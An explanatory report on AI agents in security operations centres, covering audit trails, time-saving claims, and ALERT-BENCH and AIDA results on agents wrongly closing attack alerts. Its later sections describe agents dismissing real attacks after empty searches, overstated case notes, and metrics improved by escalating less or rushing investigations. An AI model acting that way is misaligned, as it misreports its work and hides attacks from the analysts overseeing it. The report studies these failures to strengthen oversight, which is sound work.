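# Audit trails for AI-assisted security operations: keeping consequential decisions visible in automated investigation and incident response

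## How a security operations centre works and what AI agents do in it

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Much of the work is reading alerts, which detection tools send when activity matches a suspicious pattern, and deciding which ones deserve attention. Some SOCs now give part of this work to AI agents. An agent here is a language model that uses software tools to run searches or take actions, choosing each step towards a goal. It may investigate an alert, close it as harmless, or propose disabling an account. An audit trail is the set of linked records that lets someone later reconstruct what happened in such a case, on what evidence, and with whose permission.

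### The path of an alert

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or the installation of an update. An incident is an occurrence that puts information or an information system in actual or imminent jeopardy without lawful authority, or that breaks or threatens to break a law or a security policy. One example in the guidance is an attacker who takes over user accounts through phishing emails and then uses the accounts for financial fraud. A SOC has to find the few incidents among a very large number of events.

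Detection tools on laptops, mail servers and the network compare activity with their rules. When a rule matches, the tool sends an alert to the SIEM (security information and event management), the system that stores the organisation's security logs and makes them searchable. There the alert joins a queue for triage, the first decision on it. In many SOCs, a first tier of analysts does only triage. The analyst either closes the alert as harmless, usually with no further review, or escalates it to another analyst for deeper investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that closing a true attack lets it proceed undetected, while escalating harmless activity takes up analysts' attention and adds to their overload.

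The deeper investigation pulls together related activity from several logs and tries to establish what happened, on which machines and through which accounts. If the findings meet the organisation's criteria, somebody declares an incident and the response begins. The response includes containment, which limits the attack, for example by isolating a computer from the network or disabling an account. A team that cuts an attacker off at once loses the chance to watch what the attacker does, and Nelson and colleagues treat the balance between quick recovery and fuller investigation as a choice for each incident. The team also reports the incident to colleagues and managers and, where law or contract requires it, to customers, regulators or the police. In the same guidance, Nelson and colleagues give high priority to recording the actions people take during an investigation, keeping those records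 unaltered and tracking where they came from. They accept a paper logbook as one way to do this.

### Why most alerts are harmless

People who write detection rules aim for broad coverage, so the rules often fire on common patterns. Many of the resulting alerts are benign triggers, meaning the rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. An administrator who logs in at midnight to install an update can look much like an intruder in the log. Only local context can distinguish the two, and somebody has to gather it. Tsegai and colleagues drew a test sample of 1,247 alerts from recorded host and network data, and 433 of those came from a single rule that fires when somebody successfully logs in to a mail server. Another 25 recorded an antivirus program updating its database.

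The volumes in a working SOC are far larger. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts collected by one SOC between 2018 and 2022. Analysts there faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01%, or ten in every 100,000, related to true attacks. A further 27% concerned attempts that never led to a compromise, so a harmless alert may still involve an attacker. At one minute per alert, even 24,000 alerts would take an analyst 400 hours, or fifty eight-hour shifts. Other organisations will have different numbers, but the complaint is common and predates AI agents. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) is a qualitative study of SOC analysts' views on false alarms.

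No team reads a queue like that in full. Nelson and colleagues recommend using technical filters to reduce the data to an amount people can review. SOCs commonly leave the lowest-scoring alerts unread, as they did long before anyone used language models.

### Playbooks and agents

An older way to handle the overload is the playbook, a fixed sequence of automated response steps. A playbook for an unusual sign-in might compare the address with a list of known malicious ones, look for failed logins in the previous hour, and open a ticket if either check finds something. Anyone can read these steps before they run. Afterwards, a reviewer who has the alert, the check results and the right version of the playbook can work out which steps ran and why. However, the procedure stays the same even when a case is unusual. Fixed analysis methods may take in a good deal of context, as Tsegai and colleagues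 observe, but they do not decide what else to look for when the evidence is insufficient.

Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, describe AI agents as running a continuous loop of planning, acting, reflecting and improving around a foundation model. In alert work, the loop consists mostly of tool calls. A tool call is one search or action that the agent requests, with its arguments (which log, which account, which hours) and the result that comes back. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested could fetch related alerts by rule, computer and time, follow an address or user name through the logs, count alerts over a period, or pick out spikes and rare combinations, in whatever order they chose. After each result, the model chooses whether to search again, and where, or to stop and give a verdict.

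In their survey, Lazer and colleagues place AI systems on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4. At level 2, a system uses tools with preset logic, which is close to a playbook with a language model inside it. At level 3, it plans and acts with little oversight, and at level 4 it plans, acts and learns continuously. They rate level 4 as "hard to audit", but auditing becomes difficult at lower levels too, because once a system picks its own searches, a reviewer cannot tell from its design alone what it looked at.

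### Anthropic's investigation tool

In May 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described CLUE ("Claude Looks Up Evidence"), a tool that its security team had built and was using. Because the description appeared on a product blog and Anthropic makes both the tool and the model inside it, it is better evidence of how CLUE works than of how well it works.

CLUE has two parts. The triage part handles each incoming alert before a human analyst sees it. Claude gathers context from Slack messages, internal documents, code repositories and data warehouses, and assigns a disposition, which is a verdict of false positive, true positive, malicious or expected behaviour. It also assigns a confidence score, so that analysts know where to look first. Slack messages can provide context that is missing from security logs. For example, if an alert reports a burst of configuration changes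 and the responsible team discussed planned maintenance that morning, the discussion may settle the matter.

In the investigation part, an analyst types a question in ordinary language. An orchestrator agent directs sub-agents that run database queries in parallel, then combines their findings into a summary. An average session involves 25 tool calls, including nearly 11 queries. In Anthropic's example, Claude checked whether three contractors had opened any documents in the past two months that they should not have. It made a plan, wrote the queries, produced a summary with recommendations, and showed every query it had run. Anthropic estimates that this took minutes instead of at least half a day.

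The account describes CLUE producing verdicts, summaries and recommendations, but does not mention it carrying out containment. This fits Anthropic's advice to others in *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), which recommends a triage agent with read-only access to the SIEM and a minimal set of tools (query, think, report). The agent gives a structured verdict that a human can accept, reject or escalate, and the advice leaves containment decisions to humans.

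The CLUE team debated how far to constrain the agent. Its first instinct was to write playbooks and define every step. It came to prefer giving Claude a goal and a set of permitted tools and data, because Claude often followed paths the team would not have prescribed, and some of these turned up context the team would have missed. BSidesSF's *AI's Bitter Lesson for SOCs* (2025), the abstract of a talk by people at Anthropic at a security conference in San Francisco, had already suggested that forcing AI to imitate analysts' workflows may hold back both machines and humans.

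Anthropic says that, with this freedom, CLUE may investigate the same alert differently on different days. It regards the variation as useful because a second path sometimes finds what the first one missed. But it also means that nobody can find out what the agent did in an earlier investigation by running it again. If the software did not store the searches and results at the time, they are lost. The model can write an explanation afterwards, but it has no special access to the old investigation. Anthropic's team stores every transcript, and says that reviewers can see from it exactly what Claude examined and how it reached its conclusion. The first claim is easier to accept than the second, because a list of searches does not prove which result decided the verdict.

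Human analysts have a similar weakness. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports a study in which twelve employees of one SOC judged real alarms from their own workplace and then explained their reasons. They judged 83% of cases correctly but rarely gave correct justifications. The sample is small, but the result gives little reason to think that SOCs kept good records of their reasoning before they used agents. Software can at least record every search an agent makes automatically.

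### One investigation, step by step

The following example, including its times and numbers, is invented. A finance employee's account signs in at night from an internet address it has not used before, and a few minutes later a mail-forwarding rule appears in the mailbox. A triage agent with read-only access takes the resulting alert.

| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14 | Sign-in | The account signs in from the new address with the correct password. |
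| 02:19 | Mail rule | A new rule in the mailbox starts forwarding messages that contain the word "invoice" to an outside address. |
| 02:20 | Alert in | The detection tool sends an alert about the sign-in, and the agent starts work. |
| 02:21 | Search 1 | The agent requests 90 days of sign-in history. The result shows sign-ins in working hours only, from two familiar addresses. |
| 02:22 | Search 2 | The agent requests the current mailbox settings and finds the forwarding rule. |
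| 02:23 | Search 3 | The agent searches the mail activity log from 02:14 onwards. The search returns no records. |
| 02:24 | Verdict | The agent escalates the alert as a suspected account takeover. |
| 02:25 | Case note and proposed action | The agent writes a note for the analyst on duty and proposes disabling the account. |

The mail activity log lists the messages an account opens, sends and forwards, as well as changes to its mail rules. In this company it reaches the SIEM 40 minutes late. Entries for 02:14 become searchable at 02:54, so search 3, which ran without an error at 02:23, could not have found anything, whatever the intruder was doing.

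The agent's wording in the case note can affect what the analyst does next. "No mail has left the account" would be unfounded, and an analyst who believed it might not hurry to warn the company's customers about false invoices. "The mail log holds no entries yet for this period" would be accurate, and the analyst would know to look again after 02:54. The gap could also have changed the verdict. If the agent had skipped search 2, the only sign of the forwarding rule would have been in the late log. The agent would have had an unusual sign-in and an empty result, and might have been tempted to close the alert. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents often treat an empty result as support for closing.

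By nine in the morning, the delayed entries have reached the log. An investigator who repeats search 3 with the same arguments now gets a page of entries, and may well conclude that the agent overlooked them. Only a copy of the result as it stood at 02:23 can show that the agent's search did not return them.

### Trace, decision record and audit trail

A copy of that kind belongs in the trace, the machine-level record of everything the agent read, requested and received in one investigation. For the sign-in case, the trace holds the alert, the three searches with their arguments and times, the three results, and the text the agent produced. The test software of Tsegai and colleagues keeps a similar transcript. It stores a rejected query with the server's error message, so a reader can tell a failed search from one that ran properly and found nothing. Sometimes a reader needs more information,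 as with search 3, which ran properly and found nothing, just as it would have in a quiet mailbox. To interpret that result, the reader also needs a record in the trace of how up to date the mail log was at the time.

An ordinary session has 25 tool calls, so its trace is long and hard to read, and few people will go through it unless something has already gone wrong. The decision record is a short text for human readers that states one decision, the evidence for it, the gaps in that evidence, and who authorised it. SOCs need one for each consequential decision, meaning a decision that ends scrutiny, changes a live system, or starts or stops an incident response. Disabling the finance account is consequential because it locks an employee out of a live system. Closing the alert would also have been consequential, but running search 1 is not.

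The audit trail links the traces, decision records and approvals. In the constructed case, a reader could start from the disabled account, find which analyst approved the action, open the decision record the analyst saw when approving it, and follow the link from its sentence about the mail log to the empty result from 02:23. The reader may need the trail weeks after the action. At the SOC in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, staff could detect most true attacks within a day, but the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average.

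## How much time the agents save

Published figures for the time AI saves security analysts range from about 11% to 95%. Much of this variation exists because the figures cover different parts of the work. Teams also start and stop timing at different points, so the definitions below describe common usage rather than a standard.

| Measure | Usual clock | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the start of malicious activity to the alert | Attacks that never set off an alert |
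| Time to triage | From the alert's arrival to the decision to close or escalate it | Whether the decision was right, and any work it passes to somebody else |
| Time to investigate | From the moment someone opens the case to a finding | The wait before anyone opened it |
| Time to respond | From the alert, or from the opening of an incident, to containment or full resolution | Attacks that somebody closed as harmless, because they never become incidents |

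In the invented sign-in case, the alert arrived at 02:20 and the agent escalated it at 02:24, so the time to triage was four minutes, but the intruder still had the account. If the analyst on duty had approved the proposed action at 07:00, the time to respond would have been four hours and forty minutes, and a faster agent would barely have shortened it.

### Trials that measured accuracy as well as speed

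The best-controlled evidence on triage comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which a Microsoft employee tested the company's own agent for sorting emails that staff report as phishing. In the trial, 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 emails from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders had found 11 of the 93 malicious. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. One worked without AI, another saw the agent's verdict and a short reason for each email, and a third received the emails in the agent's order, suspected phishing first, without knowing that an AI had sorted them. The analysts' pay depended on both speed and accuracy.

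Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. He calculated this for a workflow in which analysts read only the emails the agent judges malicious and the software closes the rest. The rate is the share of malicious emails among those the analyst receives, multiplied by the share of those that the analyst recognises, divided by the average time per email. With 11 malicious emails in 93, an analyst without the agent opens about eight and a half emails for every malicious one, while an analyst who receives only the emails the agent judges malicious opens one, provided the agent makes no mistakes.

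Most of the gain therefore comes from emails that nobody has to read. Bono attributes 83% of it to the shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. When analysts read the whole queue with the agent's verdicts, they took 50.5 seconds per email on average, against 56.9 seconds in the group without AI. This 11% saving could easily be due to chance in a trial of this size.

The 6.5-fold gain was also calculated for a perfect agent, because the agent happened to make no errors on those 93 emails. In Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples, about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts were right, and it caught about 80% of the malicious emails. At those rates, Bono estimates a gain of about five times. Analysts would appear five times as productive even though one malicious email in five would go unread. Analysts and the agent together would catch 70% of the malicious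 emails, compared with 79% for analysts working alone, although the trial could not distinguish that difference from chance.

A trial of deeper investigations also found large savings. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, randomly assigned 148 people with varying SOC experience to work with or without an agent made by Dropzone AI. Each investigated two simulated alerts, one about access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. According to Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*, the group with the agent averaged 58 minutes on the storage alert, against 105 for the manual group (45% less), and 30 minutes on the login alert, against 78 (61% less).

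Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) also reports whether participants correctly judged that a case needed further action. On the storage alert, 97% were correct with the agent and 68% without it. On the login alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. The Alliance advertises this as "22–29% more accurate", but the differences are in percentage points. Dropzone commissioned the study, though the Alliance states that its own analysts handled the data and that Dropzone had no influence on the content.

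Two alerts are a narrow basis for a general claim, and somebody had already escalated both. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that they focused on investigations where people must validate a malicious finding. The results therefore concern the minority of alerts that get a full investigation, and cannot show whether an agent would correctly close the harmless majority.

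### Measurements in working SOCs

Studies in a working SOC are more realistic, but researchers have less control over who uses the tool and for which tasks. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving et al., 2026) describes fourteen months in a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked as first-tier analysts and built an agent to help with tickets. The agent gathered evidence and drafted the report, and a human analyst made every decision to close a ticket. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the work, so no vendor had a stake in the result, but the researchers were evaluating their own tool.

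Other analysts used the agent on 108 real tickets. Three of them handled 100 of these, enough to compare their times using the agent with the manual times they had estimated in earlier interviews.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Own estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a novel case |
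| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

Based on these times and follow-up interviews, Banstola and colleagues estimate a time saving of 30% to 50%. The measured times include interruptions, so they may overstate how long the work took. But nobody timed the manual baseline, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and may have picked those it handled well. A5's figures are consistent with a saving only if most of those 19 tickets were complex. Nobody independently checked whether the closures were right. The analysts' final verdict matched the agent's draft on 67% of tickets, but they had read the draft before deciding, so this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

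The study also shows how checking can use up the time the agent saves. Early on, one analyst insisted on repeating the agent's lookups by hand. If every analyst did that, the agent would only add to the work.

Microsoft's earlier studies tested an assistant that answers analysts' requests, which is simpler than an agent that works through a queue. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) gave participants four tasks, such as summarising an incident and analysing a script. In the trial with 149 novices, those with the assistant were about 26% faster. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey that grades the evidence in this field, classes that trial as an unblinded vendor self-evaluation without peer review. According to Microsoft's headline figures, relayed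 in Futurum Group's *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security*, experienced analysts were 22% faster and 7% more accurate with the assistant.

Microsoft then studied live operations in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), which compared 89 organisations that had adopted the assistant with 88 similar ones that had not, across 95,522 incidents. In the third month after adoption, adopters resolved incidents about 30% faster than the comparison group would suggest. The first two months showed no reliable difference, and the third-month result only just reached statistical significance. The authors acknowledge that an organisation might have used the same budget increase to buy the assistant and hire more analysts, which would produce the same pattern.

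The study measured the time from when an analyst first opened an incident to when someone marked it resolved, so an incident that waited two days in the queue and then took ten minutes would count as ten minutes. It excluded incidents that took longer than 12 hours and did not measure whether the resolutions were correct.

### What teams report about their own systems

The largest reported time savings come from organisations describing systems they built or sell. Elastic, which sells security software, reports that its internal security team cut alert triage from 30 minutes to under 3. The team uses Elastic's own products and handles tens of thousands of alerts a month.

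Part of that speed comes from fixed database queries rather than language models. When an alert concerns an internet address, the system first runs up to 16 of these queries. One looks for a low-risk sign-in from the same address within the past 24 hours. If any query finds a match, the system closes the alert at once and labels it with the reason. Elastic prefers queries for the obvious cases because they are fast, inexpensive, and give the same answer every time, and because a reviewer can read the rule. The rule can still be wrong, however. The published sign-in query matches the address without checking which user the alert concerns, so an intruder working through a compromised laptop in the same office could satisfy it.

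For the remaining alerts, the software collects information such as the user's job and recent sign-ins from more than 20 sources and passes it to a triage agent. If the agent classifies an alert as a false positive with high confidence, the system closes it, typically within a minute of its arrival. Otherwise the alert goes on to more specialised agents and becomes a case for an analyst.

The time saved depends on the baseline. Elastic uses 30 minutes for a manual investigation in its headline, but "15 minutes or more" in its description of the first agent. Against a 15-minute baseline, a three-minute investigation saves 12 minutes instead of 27. This before-and-after account comes from a company that sells the software involved, and times alone don't measure how many closures were right.

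In InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, the architect of a system for a large telecoms operator reports that the system cut mean time to detect and mean time to respond by about 40% each. Its agents classify events, write new detection rules and propose containment, and a reviewer agent checks each proposal against coded safety limits. The operator ran an internal benchmark comparing the system with its previous architecture on the same classes of incident. The article gives the results only as percentages, without the underlying times or the number of incidents, and gives no error rate for triage.

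The new architecture also added a conventional statistical filter that scores incoming data and passes only unusual activity to the agents, so some of the 40% may come from the filter. The human work of writing each rule also fell from about three hours to fifteen minutes, and a new rule can shorten detection without making any analyst faster. A month earlier, CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026) had described what appears to be the same system, at the French operator Orange, as "in active development with a rollout underway", with shorter times as a goal. The 40% is therefore best read as an early internal result.

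Other claims are harder to check. *SherAgent* (2026) includes a survey of ten practitioners who already checked the tool's output every day. Half said they saved more than ten minutes per investigation, but this was their impression, and the tool's developers ran the survey. In the Help Net Security article *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, an author from the vendor Exaforce says its product cut one customer's mean time to investigate by 95%. The article gives no baseline time, method or accuracy figure, so another SOC cannot use the percentage to predict its own saving.

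### The cost of checking, over one day

To see where the hours go once agents handle triage, suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts in a day and a manual investigation takes 30 minutes. The agents escalate 110 alerts and close the other 890, and people re-read a sample of the closures. These volumes are invented.

| Work for people | Alerts | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents: investigate everything | 1,000 | 30 | 500 |
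| With agents: investigate what they escalate | 110 | 30 | 55 |
| With agents: re-read 5% of closures | About 45 | 10 | About 7 |

People would spend about 62 hours instead of 500. Re-reading the sample of closures is a small part of that, and takes as long as handling 15 extra escalations. Even re-reading all 890 closures would take only about 148 hours and bring the total to 203. A SOC that skips the sample saves roughly one analyst's working day but loses its main way of seeing the agents' mistakes.

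The 55-hour estimate may be too low, because escalated alerts tend to be the difficult ones. Participants in the Cloud Security Alliance trial needed 58 minutes for the storage alert even with an agent's help. At that pace, 110 escalations would take 106 hours. The estimate also omits the work of running the agents. At the telecoms operator, engineers who used to write detection rules now maintain the safety limits and audit what the agents produce.

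A larger flaw in the comparison is that hardly any SOC would have spent the 500 hours. Bono and colleagues cite an estimate by Vectra AI, a security vendor, that as many as 67% of security incidents go unresolved. If the same share of the 1,000 alerts went uninvestigated, people would have spent 165 hours investigating the other 330. The agents would then save about 103 hours instead of 438.

The agents would also examine 670 alerts that nobody would otherwise have opened. This gain in coverage may be worth more than the hours saved, but its value depends on how well the agents investigate. An alert that an agent has closed looks finished in the records, so an analyst has less reason to go back to it than to one that is visibly unread.

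### How wrong closures improve the average

An agent can reduce a SOC's average time per alert by escalating fewer alerts, without doing any part of the work faster. Suppose that closing an alert takes 3 minutes and that an escalated alert takes 30 minutes in total. If the agent escalates 20 alerts out of 100, the average is 8.4 minutes. If somebody changes its instructions and it escalates only 10, the average falls to 5.7 minutes, a reduction of 32%. The average would be the same whether the ten extra alerts it closed were all harmless or included several real attacks.

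Time to respond has a similar weakness. A real attack that an agent closes as benign never becomes an incident, so its response time never enters the average. If those attacks are the subtle ones that would have taken longest to resolve, missing them improves the published average.

An agent can also lower the average time to triage by rushing an investigation, for example by closing an alert after one empty search instead of looking further. In the sign-in case, skipping the search that found the forwarding rule would have cut the time to triage from four minutes to about three. If the agent had then closed the alert, the average would have improved, but the intruder would still have had access to the mailbox.

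## How automated triage misses attacks without anyone noticing

An analyst who opens a false alarm soon finds out that it was one, and can complain about the rule or the agent that sent it. When an agent closes a real attack as harmless, people discover the mistake only if somebody rereads the case or the attack later does damage they notice. A SOC therefore cannot learn from its ordinary statistics how many attacks its agents miss. Researchers can measure this number by giving agents alerts already known to be real attacks or false alarms, without telling the agents which are which.

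### The ALERT-BENCH test

Tsegai and colleagues built such a test, ALERT-BENCH, around the sample of 1,247 alerts described earlier. They took four days of recorded logs containing a multi-stage attack and replayed them through a working SIEM, whose detection rules produced the alerts. Other researchers had already labelled the attacker's events in the logs. In the sample, 225 alerts came from the attack and 1,022 from ordinary activity. An agent received one alert at a time and had to search the SIEM for anything else it needed before escalating or closing it.

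The study compared five common ways of organising an agent's work. All five used the same search tools and the same model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

| Approach | How it works | Searches allowed | Attack alerts closed, out of 225 | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Reads the alert, makes a few searches and gives a verdict | 3 | 91 | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 7 | 115 | 51.1% |
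| ReAct | Chooses each search in the light of the last result | 5 | 116 | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 5 in each | 122 | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising its verdict | 10 | 158 | 70.2% |

The false-negative rate is the share of real attack alerts that the agent wrongly closed. The counts for Self-Refine and ReAct are derived from other figures in the study. Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, missed the fewest attacks and used the fewest tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), at about 5,000 per alert. Chain-of-Verification used more than 33,000 per alert and missed 67 more attack alerts.

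The five approaches often missed different alerts. At least one of them escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), and all five missed the other 26. A SOC could in principle run all five and escalate every alert that at least one flagged, but its analysts would also receive 143 harmless alerts, and it would pay for five investigations each time. Even so, the differences suggest that the model could have recognised most of the attacks it missed if the investigation had gone differently.

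### How good closures can hide bad misses

Direct-Prompt's results would look respectable on a dashboard. It escalated 134 of 225 attack alerts, a recall of 0.596. Tsegai and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.744, which combines recall with precision, the share of escalated alerts that were really attacks. Together, these figures imply that Direct-Prompt raised one false alarm and missed 91 attack alerts.

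| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts | 134 | 91 | 225 |
| Harmless alerts | 1 | 1,021 | 1,022 |
| Total | 135 | 1,112 | 1,247 |

Of the 1,112 alerts that the agent closed, 1,021 were harmless, so 91.8% of its closures were correct. Its escalations were almost always right too, yet four in ten attack alerts never reached an analyst. These reconstructed figures imply that the agent dismissed 91 attack alerts, which matches the count for Direct-Prompt in the study's later comparison with its own system.

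Closure accuracy looks high because most alerts are harmless. An agent that closed every alert in the sample without reading it would be right 82% of the time. In the four-year SOC study described earlier, only about 0.01% of alerts related to true attacks, so closing everything would be right about 99.99% of the time. If an agent with Direct-Prompt's false-negative rate handled 24,000 alerts in that SOC in one day, about two or three would relate to true attacks, and the agent would close about one of those. More than 99.99% of its closures would be correct, and a small random sample of them would almost never include the mistake.

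The false-negative rate avoids this weakness because it divides misses by the number of attacks instead of the number of closures. But a SOC can calculate it only if it knows how many attacks there were, including those its agents closed.

### How the investigations went wrong

Tsegai and colleagues kept a transcript of all 6,235 investigations, one for each approach on each alert, and analysed what the agents searched for and what they got back. The clearest pattern was that ReAct and Direct-Prompt closed attack alerts far more often when none of their searches returned a record. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts in that case, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

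ReAct wrongly closed 25 more attack alerts than Direct-Prompt, and the entire difference came from investigations that found no records. When there was at least one record to read, each approach closed 47 attack alerts. When there were none, ReAct closed 69 and Direct-Prompt closed 44. ReAct's escalation rate also fell as empty results accumulated, from 86.5% of attack alerts when every search returned something to 11.9% after two empty results.

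In the invented sign-in case, a search came back empty because the log was late. An agent may also get an empty result by searching the wrong hour or the wrong computer. None of the five approaches checked whether the agent had searched enough of the relevant activity before it relied on an empty result. Across all five, 1,148 closures followed investigations that retrieved no records, and 937 of them (81.6%) were correct. An agent that closed every alert in the sample unread would be right almost exactly as often.

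Empty searches account for only 211 of the 602 wrong closures, however. In the other 391, the agent found at least one record and still closed the alert. The link between empty searches and wrong closures may also be partly indirect, because an attack step that leaves few traces would produce more empty searches and be harder to recognise in any case.

Asking the agent to check its own verdicts made them less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts during its review, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 right ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly switched to escalating alerts, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification mostly switched to closing them, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine had retrieved no new records and had only reinterpreted the ones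 it had already read. Both reviews took place in the same conversation as the investigation, so the reviewer started from the investigator's account of the case.

The agents also did no extra work before closing an alert. In each approach, the number of searches before closing and before escalating differed by at most 25%. In four of the five approaches, the agents had less evidence when they closed an alert than when they escalated one. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before closing and 1.24 before escalating, while Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 and 2.55. Some of this difference is natural, since harmless activity may leave fewer related records. But an agent that stops when it runs out of records will treat an attack that leaves few records the same way.

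### AIDA, a stricter procedure for closing alerts

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these faults. It divides the work among four components that share a ledger. The software can add entries to the ledger but never overwrite them, so earlier evidence and verdicts remain there even when the system later reaches a different verdict.

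The Strategist, a language model, reads the alert and chooses what to search for. The Executor, ordinary software without a language model, runs each search and records the outcome in the ledger as "records found", "nothing found", or "search failed". After at most five searches, the Strategist must give a verdict and cite the ledger entries that support it.

A separate model, the Adversary, then tests that verdict. It receives the alert, the evidence and the verdict, but not the Strategist's private reasoning, so it cannot simply follow the same reasoning. It may object that the evidence contradicts the verdict, or that a specific piece of missing evidence could change it. A third model, the Judge, checks the verdict and the objection against the evidence. It can decide the case or send it back with a note on what to look for, up to three rounds in all.

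The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate. It can close with either positive evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing, but an empty search by itself is not enough.

In one example from the study, an account logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes from a single internal address. The Strategist classified this as an attack with a stated confidence of 0.95 because the logins were too close together for a person. The Adversary pointed out that the ledger contained no failed or external logins, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

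On the same 1,247 alerts, and with the same model, AIDA did far better than any of the five approaches.

| | Direct-Prompt | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts closed | 91 (40.4%) | 7 (3.1%) |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 1 | 12 |
| Share of all alerts sent to analysts | 10.8% | 18.4% |
| Share of closures that were correct | 91.8% | 99.3% |

Analysts would receive 95 more alerts than with Direct-Prompt, and 84 of those would be real attack alerts, so little of the extra work would be wasted. The search pattern also changed, with AIDA averaging 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. An investigation cost about 11 cents and took just under 13 seconds.

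The debate between the models reduced false alarms but did not catch any attacks that the Strategist had missed. The Judge overturned the Strategist in 31 of the 1,247 cases, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had marked for escalation. When the Strategist ran without the Adversary and the Judge on 300 of the alerts, it caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system. It raised five false alarms instead of one and used less than a fifth of the tokens.

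Most of the reduction in missed attacks therefore seems to come from how the Strategist investigates, and its instructions are a likely reason. It is told that closing an alert is the riskier decision, that it should try other searches when the first ones return little, and that in reconnaissance, where an attacker probes a system for weak points, the alert itself may be the only evidence. A SOC could give a single agent these instructions at little extra cost. Adding a separate judge would then mainly spare analysts some false alarms.

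### Limits of the ALERT-BENCH results

That advice about reconnaissance suits the test material very well. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from an intruder scanning a web server for directories or for weaknesses in WordPress, the website software. AIDA missed only three of these. The other five alerts came from scans of network services and attempts to gain higher privileges, and AIDA missed four of them. Five alerts are too few to establish a miss rate for those activities, but the overall rate of 3.1% reflects almost only web reconnaissance. For three of AIDA's seven misses, the logs also contain a harmless line that is identical apart from its time and process number, so the line alone was not enough to identify the attack.

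The authors also designed AIDA after studying how the other approaches failed on these same 1,247 alerts. They adjusted its instructions on a separate set of 170 alerts, but those came from the same recording. They then ran AIDA on a second recording from the same collection, with a wider range of attacks, and it missed one of the 20 attack alerts. The Strategist had searched for a web address that the intruder requested only once, found nothing beyond the original alert, and closed it. The Adversary and the Judge agreed. The authors report no results for the five other approaches on that recording, so it cannot show how much of AIDA's advantage would hold on other data.

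A false-negative rate of 40% also doesn't mean that an agent would overlook 40% of intrusions. The intruder in the main recording set off alerts repeatedly, and even the worst of the five approaches escalated 67 of them. An analyst who received any one of those might have uncovered the rest. To measure how often triage misses an entire attack, a study has to follow each attack across all its alerts.

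### Results with newer models

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) counted both alerts and whole attacks, and used Gemini 4, a much newer model than GPT-4.1. The data came from a simulated company of 200 people with 26 types of attack. Conventional software first combined weak signals into alerts, and the model then decided which alerts an analyst should see.

In a two-day simulated run, Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to 3.3. It also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack. This left 12 of the 39 attacks that the conventional software had detected with no open alert. A SOC that tracked only false alarms would have seen a 90% improvement while losing almost a third of the attacks it had already detected.

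Canale then put the model in a more cautious pipeline. Better-tuned software produced the alerts, and a fixed policy decided which ones the model could close. Any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to an analyst, as did certain rare and severe signals. The model could close the rest only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9. Over three simulated runs, the software detected 127 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of what the model decided, and none of the other 25 disappeared.

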